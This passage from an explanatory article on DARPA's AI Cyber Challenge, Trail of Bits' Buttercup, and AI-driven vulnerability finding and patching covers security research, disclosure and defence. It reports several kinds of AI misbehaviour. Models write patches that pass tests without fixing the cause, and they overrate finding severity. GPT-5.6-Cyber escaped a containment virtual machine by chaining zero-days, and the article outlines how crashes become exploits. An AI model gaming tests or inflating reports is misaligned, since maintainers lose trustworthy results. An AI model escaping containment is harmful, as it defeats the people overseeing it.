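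In the patching test, Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent from Team Atlanta's system, correctly patched 31. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of MultiRetrieval's were wrong. The model fees were only $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, but checking each agent's patches by hand took one person a week. Buttercup's patches faced a harder test than the agents' did because they had to stop every team's PoVs, so a smaller share of its accepted patches may be wrong.

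Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these simple methods reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. That seems plausible, because the finalists lost many points to mundane problems. For example, the PDFBox challenges came with their own copy of the Java fuzzer, which replaced the one that some systems had installed. One flaw in systemd, a component of most Linux systems, caused a crash only the second time an input ran. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but systems that tried it once discarded valid PoVs.

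The teams did solve problems that these tools failed to solve, including 16 flaws that neither agent had patched correctly. They had also improved in the year since the semifinal. Entrants found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final, and the average time to patch one fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

### Vulnerabilities nobody planted

Counts of the zero-days found in the final range from 18 to 27. DARPA announced 18 when it named the winners, 12 in Java and six in C. Maintainers had discovered and patched one of the C bugs in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 in ten projects and found that the teams had patched 12. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, mentions 27 candidate issues, all of which the security firm Ada Logics reproduced. The fund helped report the bugs to the projects.

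The counts seem to come from different stages of the same work. DARPA gave its figure while disclosures were still under way, Zhang and colleagues counted distinct vulnerabilities in the organizers' database, and Woeste's 27 are candidates from before anyone had decided which mattered. No published list matches the three counts item by item, so the exact differences remain uncertain.

Several of the 27 did not need to be reported to the maintainers as security problems. Other code changes had removed some before engineers reproduced them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others fell outside what a project considers a security flaw. POI's developers, for instance, tell users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't consider a file that merely causes one a vulnerability. In most of the Java finds on Zhang and colleagues' list, a program runs out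 of memory or stack space. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup found at least one vulnerability that the organizers had not planted. Fuzzing Brain found six, according to Sheng and colleagues, and Team Atlanta reports that it also found six.

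## The open-source release and its meaning for attackers and defenders

### Three versions of the code

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems, so Trail of Bits published the code it had submitted to the semifinal and the final. Neither version is of much practical use now, because Trail of Bits does not maintain the code and both versions rely on DARPA's contest servers, which have shut down.

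The firm also released a third version, which the rules did not require. Brown said on OpenSSF's podcast that the team spent the month before DEF CON detaching Buttercup from the contest's infrastructure and scaling it down to run on a laptop. This version needs at least 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of free disk space, and it works best on Linux machines with x86-64 processors. It also needs an API key, which lets a program send paid queries to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Users can set a spending limit. Buttercup finds and patches a planted flaw in a sample project in less than 10 minutes, and Brown thought $100 of credit was enough for such a demonstration. Organizations with more money can scale the system back up and run it on private code.

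The hardest requirement to meet is that the target be a C or Java project in the OSS-Fuzz format with working harnesses. Such projects have often been through years of fuzzing, so the easy flaws are probably gone. If nobody has fuzzed a project before, a developer must write the harnesses first. A project as large as Wireshark may not fit on the disk.

*Buttercup (CRS)*, an entry in the software directory AlternativeTo, lists Buttercup's license as AGPL-3.0. Anyone may use and change software under this license, but those who distribute a modified version, or let others use one over a network, must share its source code. The entry also lists 1,498 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), 166 copies made for separate development, and 58 open issues, though these numbers measure interest more than use.

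It is unclear how much work went into the repository in 2026. Brown said on the podcast that Trail of Bits would keep a significant part of its prize money for maintenance, and that it had already made quite a few updates and accepted small contributions from outsiders. The podcast came out in February 2026 but was recorded about a month after the release, so his remarks describe the autumn of 2025.

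### Use since the contest

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered each team another $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software, according to Trail of Bits. There seems to be no public account of what Buttercup's team did with this offer. There also seems to be no public record of Buttercup finding a vulnerability in a real project since the contest, or of a maintainer accepting one of its patches. The Trail of Bits project page lists talks and contest results, but no such vulnerability.

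Other finalists have more results to report. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed so far, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in and around the Linux kernel and ten elsewhere. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS, a shared framework for running cyber reasoning systems. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and Fuzzing Brain's system and has accepted a third tool, which Woeste does not name.

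Some people may be using Buttercup without reporting it. A company that runs it on private code has no reason to publish the results, and a developer who fixes a bug need not say which tool found it. But Trail of Bits likes to publicize its work, so a series of finds like Fuzzing Brain's would probably be public.

Trail of Bits now uses other tools in its own search for flaws in open-source software. In June 2026 it and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a project in which Trail of Bits engineers work with maintainers to find and fix bugs using OpenAI's models. The firm's June and July reports on the project describe work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and do not mention Buttercup.

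### From a crash to an attack

Whether the release helps attackers depends partly on how far a PoV is from a working attack. In the earlier image library example, the PoV is a file with 16 more colors than the reserved memory can hold.

An attacker first needs a real program that opens untrusted images and passes them to the same code. Some crashes can't be used in an attack because the harness calls a function in a way that no real program would. The real program also has no sanitizer, so the extra 16 colors overwrite whatever comes next in memory, often with no useful effect. To take control, the attacker has to get something worth overwriting placed there, such as the address of the code that the program will run next, and pick colors whose bytes form a useful replacement. Operating systems load code at random addresses to make that difficult, so the attacker may need a second flaw that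 reveals an address.

For some flaws, a PoV is much closer to a working attack. If a request makes a server run out of memory, sending the PoV may be enough to take the server offline. A path traversal PoV may already write a file outside the intended directory.

AI has also begun to do the remaining work of building exploits. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to contain AI agents. It escaped three times, the last time by finding three zero-days on its own and combining them into a working exploit. The contest's rule that a crash was enough is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025.

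Buttercup contains no tool for turning a crash into an attack, but it can find vulnerabilities without its patcher. An attacker could switch the patcher off, save the model fees it would have incurred, and keep the inputs that cause crashes.

### Should Trail of Bits have released it?

Part of the case for release is that defenders had been fuzzing for years with tools anyone could download for free, such as libFuzzer, Jazzer and OSS-Fuzz. Buttercup therefore gave attackers only what it added to those tools, mainly the model-written seeds and the automation. The other finalists had to publish their systems too. Buttercup produces patches, which are more useful to a project's developers than to attackers. Developers can also run Buttercup on a proposed change before releasing the change, when flaws in it can't yet hurt anyone.

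Attackers, however, don't need patches, only one flaw that works, while maintainers have to deal with every report and often take a long time. A published patch can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. According to Greig's news report *Google* (2026), Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on published fixes and proofs of concept than to discover new zero-days.

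*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which made the count, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026). Among flaws found by AI, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

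Because the total doubled while the exploited share stayed stable, about twice as many flaws were exploited. Google's much narrower count rose less steeply. Greig gives 141 exploited vulnerabilities for January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be about 210. The low shares may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public this autumn, and unnoticed attacks can't be counted.

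These figures cover every tool. Buttercup's share is probably tiny, though no one has measured it. By July 2026, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) argued that the need for expertise in custom fuzzing no longer held most attackers back, because a model could now do that work. For these reasons, Buttercup's release looks defensible. Buttercup also supplies patches for the vulnerabilities it finds, but this supports the release less than it first appears to, because a patch protects nobody until people install it.

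### From a patch to a protected computer

In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to patch a planted flaw. In a real project, the maintainers then have to read the report, decide whether the flaw matters, review the patch and publish a release, which users then have to install.

All this can go quickly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged fixes for eight reported problems within hours. But the best public record of a large search looks very different. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software, partly through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected partners access to its Mythos model. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on November 2:

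| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reported findings are not all from the confirmed group, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without the outside check.

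Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a more critical count from VulnCheck, with only 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Even 629 is only 12% of the reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also shows that the list of findings grew by nearly 12,000 in two months while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

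Slow maintainers are part of the reason, but some reports also did not deserve a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The models also overrate the severity of what they find. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it receives so many. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

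Buttercup would spare maintainers some of this work, because it reproduces crashes, groups duplicates and tests patches before anyone sees the result. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws that checks every find and supplies evidence with it, and says projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. But a reproducible crash can still be unimportant. After seeing what happened to the contest's real bugs, Woeste recommends that such systems compare each crash with the project's own security policy. No published description of Buttercup includes this step. Trail of Bits likewise found that a good written policy greatly reduced false alarms.

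Patch the Planet, whose engineers supply patches as well as reports, has done better than Glasswing but also has a backlog. Trail of Bits counts 2,055 reported issues, 679 written patches and 472 merged patches. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it includes Trail of Bits reports that were closed after a closer look. Maintainers have merged about 70% of the written patches, so the backlog comes more from a lack of patches, which an automatic patcher like Buttercup's is meant to supply, than from maintainers not merging them.

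Security researchers disagree about how far to trust such a patcher. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered, and both models had a low success rate. Trail of Bits, which has an interest in the answer as OpenAI's partner in a patching project, replied that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching and published data from its own work. Six difficult cases are too few to give a general failure rate, but the mistakes resembled those Claude Code had made with the contest's flaws. The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

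A company that owns its code and employs the people who maintain it can move much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), and credited language models for the number of discoveries. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 5,100 by November 10. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged around 100 a month. The strain then falls on its customers' security teams, who have to test and install all these updates. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

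### Models that choose their own methods

Buttercup relies on fuzzing on the assumption that language models are poor at finding crashing inputs, but this assumption no longer holds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic benchmark of known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

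Newer models have not made fuzzing obsolete, however. In one Patch the Planet trial, engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, without saying how. Earlier models given such a goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber fuzzed zlib instead, on the grounds that so many people had already read the code that reading it again would be a poor use of effort.

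In less than a day, it built versions of zlib with two sanitizers, took seeds from the existing tests and wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points. It also compiled variants of the library to reach code the default build leaves out. Its most successful harness simulated an operating system that could not accept data as fast as zlib produced it, which put the library into valid but unusual states. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken one of its fuzzing experts two to three weeks. Buttercup could have used only zlib's existing harnesses.

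The model also dropped one real crash without being told to. It recorded the crash as unreachable because a program could cause it only by setting up the library in an extremely unlikely way. Under the contest's rules, a crash like that would have scored if a harness could trigger it.

Models can also find flaws that Buttercup cannot detect because they never cause a crash. Anthropic's published finds include a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates for any website, and one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports two potential flaws in the login server Keycloak that could give users more rights than they should have. It also describes a search for flaws in the compiler for Rust, a language Buttercup does not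 support.

For the Rust search, one engineer downloaded every bug report that the compiler's developers had marked as critical and gave each to a separate agent to find another security flaw with the same cause. Two models had to agree that a flaw was real before a person checked it for duplicates. One flaw made the compiler turn correct source code into a faulty program, and the developers have since fixed it.

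This work reverses part of the thinking behind Buttercup, which relied on small, hand-made tasks. Trail of Bits now advises engineers to define the result they want in detail and say almost nothing about how to reach it. When its engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they gave it a single sentence describing the type of bug, it found many, and the engineers reported nine. They still keep some of the older approach by giving each agent only one goal, because an agent asked both to find bugs and to cover the whole codebase did one far better than the other.

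Buttercup's fixed sequence of steps has very probably fallen behind as a way of finding vulnerabilities. However, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison on the same projects with the same budget, and Buttercup might do better with current models instead of those from 2025. Its patching component is closer to what Trail of Bits now considers scarce. In June 2026, the firm wrote that finding bugs had become easy, and that the hard work was confirming them, judging their severity, writing patches that maintainers would accept and coordinating disclosure.
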